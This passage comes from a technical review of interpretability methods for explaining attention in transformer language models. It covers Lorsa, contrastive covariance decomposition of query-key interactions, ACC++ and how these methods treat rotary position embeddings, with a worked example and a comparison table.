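Lorsa is less successful at simplifying the explanation of why a head attends to a token. Shrinking the queries and keys hurt accuracy, so groups of small heads still share a full-sized QK circuit. These circuits are also newly learned rather than copied from the original model, so an explanation of a Lorsa head's attention may not apply to that model.

The same team has since released Llama Scope 2, which combines Lorsa with replacements for the MLPs in Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can open a Lorsa head in an attribution graph and see which pairs of query and key features contributed most to its attention. This makes QK attributions available for an open model, though the same doubt about the replacement applies.

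Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need neither sparse autoencoders nor replacement layers. The researcher picks a property, such as an item's category, and collects query and key vectors for cases where the property matches and cases where it doesn't. The method then computes

ΔC = average of q k^T when it matches − average of q k^T when it doesn't.

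Suppose each query and key has two numbers. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is unrelated to this property. The product of the first numbers is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Every other product averages zero, so the only non-zero entry of ΔC is the top left one, which is 1 − (−1) = 2. The singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that encode the property and how many there are.

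Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories had one direction. When they exchanged two items' coordinates along these five directions, much of the attention moved from one item to the other. Exchanging coordinates along five random directions moved far less. Some attention did not move even with the category directions, so the heads also use something else.

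One study found two mechanisms in heads that recall which box holds an object. One matches the order in which the objects were listed and uses two or three directions. The other matches the object itself and uses nine or ten. Swapping the coordinates along both sets of directions moved most of the attention. The random controls make this result more convincing than many tests of attention features, but the study measured attention, not the model's answers. The method also requires researchers to know in advance which property to look for.

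### What the tools produce and how they treat rotation

| Method | What it produces | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| QK attributions | Feature pairs behind one attention score | Change a feature in chosen heads' QK circuits and watch the model's answer |
| HeadVis | Examples, groupings and feature pairs for one head | Write new sentences and watch the head's attention |
| Contrastive covariance | Query and key directions for a chosen property | Exchange coordinates and compare with random directions |
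| Lorsa | Thousands of small replacement heads | Rate their clarity and find known types of head |
| ACC++ | A graph of the signals behind each attention weight | Remove signals until attention drops |
| Rule extraction | Word patterns that raise or lower a feature | Predict activity on new texts and add distracting words |

ACC++ treats RoPE most explicitly. In the notation used for single heads earlier, it moves the rotation into the token vectors:

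s_ij · √d = (M_i x_i)^T W_Q^T W_K (N_j x_j), with M_i = W_Q⁺ R(i) W_Q and N_j = W_K⁺ R(j) W_K.

The symbol ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which undoes the projection as far as possible. Multiplying out gives exactly the usual rotary score, as long as the rows of W_Q and of W_K are linearly independent. Franco and colleagues checked the matrices and found that they meet this condition. A single decomposition of W_Q^T W_K then works for every distance.

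The formula also implies that moving both tokens forward by the same amount can change how the score is divided among the directions, although the total stays the same. For example, a head might have one rotary pair, a QK matrix with a 2 and a 1 on the diagonal, and a W_K that leaves vectors unchanged. If the rotated query and key both point along the first coordinate, the first direction supplies the entire score. After both make another quarter turn, the second direction supplies it. A label for one direction could therefore apply at one place in a text and not at another. The numbers g_ab(m) don't have this problem, because they depend only on the distance between the tokens.

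The formulas of Lee and colleagues contain no rotation. This matters most for the boxes, because a box's place in the list also affects its distance from the question, so a direction that seems to encode order could partly reflect distance. Adding filler between the boxes, so that the third box sometimes appears where the fifth usually does, would help separate order from distance.

Friedman and colleagues avoid the issue because GPT-2 adds learned position vectors to the residual stream, so position appears among the ordinary features. For example, "Both" can also raise the output feature behind the "If … then" rule, and two of the query features that attend to "Both" represent positions 69 and 81. In a model with RoPE, the "If … then" rule would need a condition on distance, since the match between the two words could weaken or reverse as the distance between them grows.
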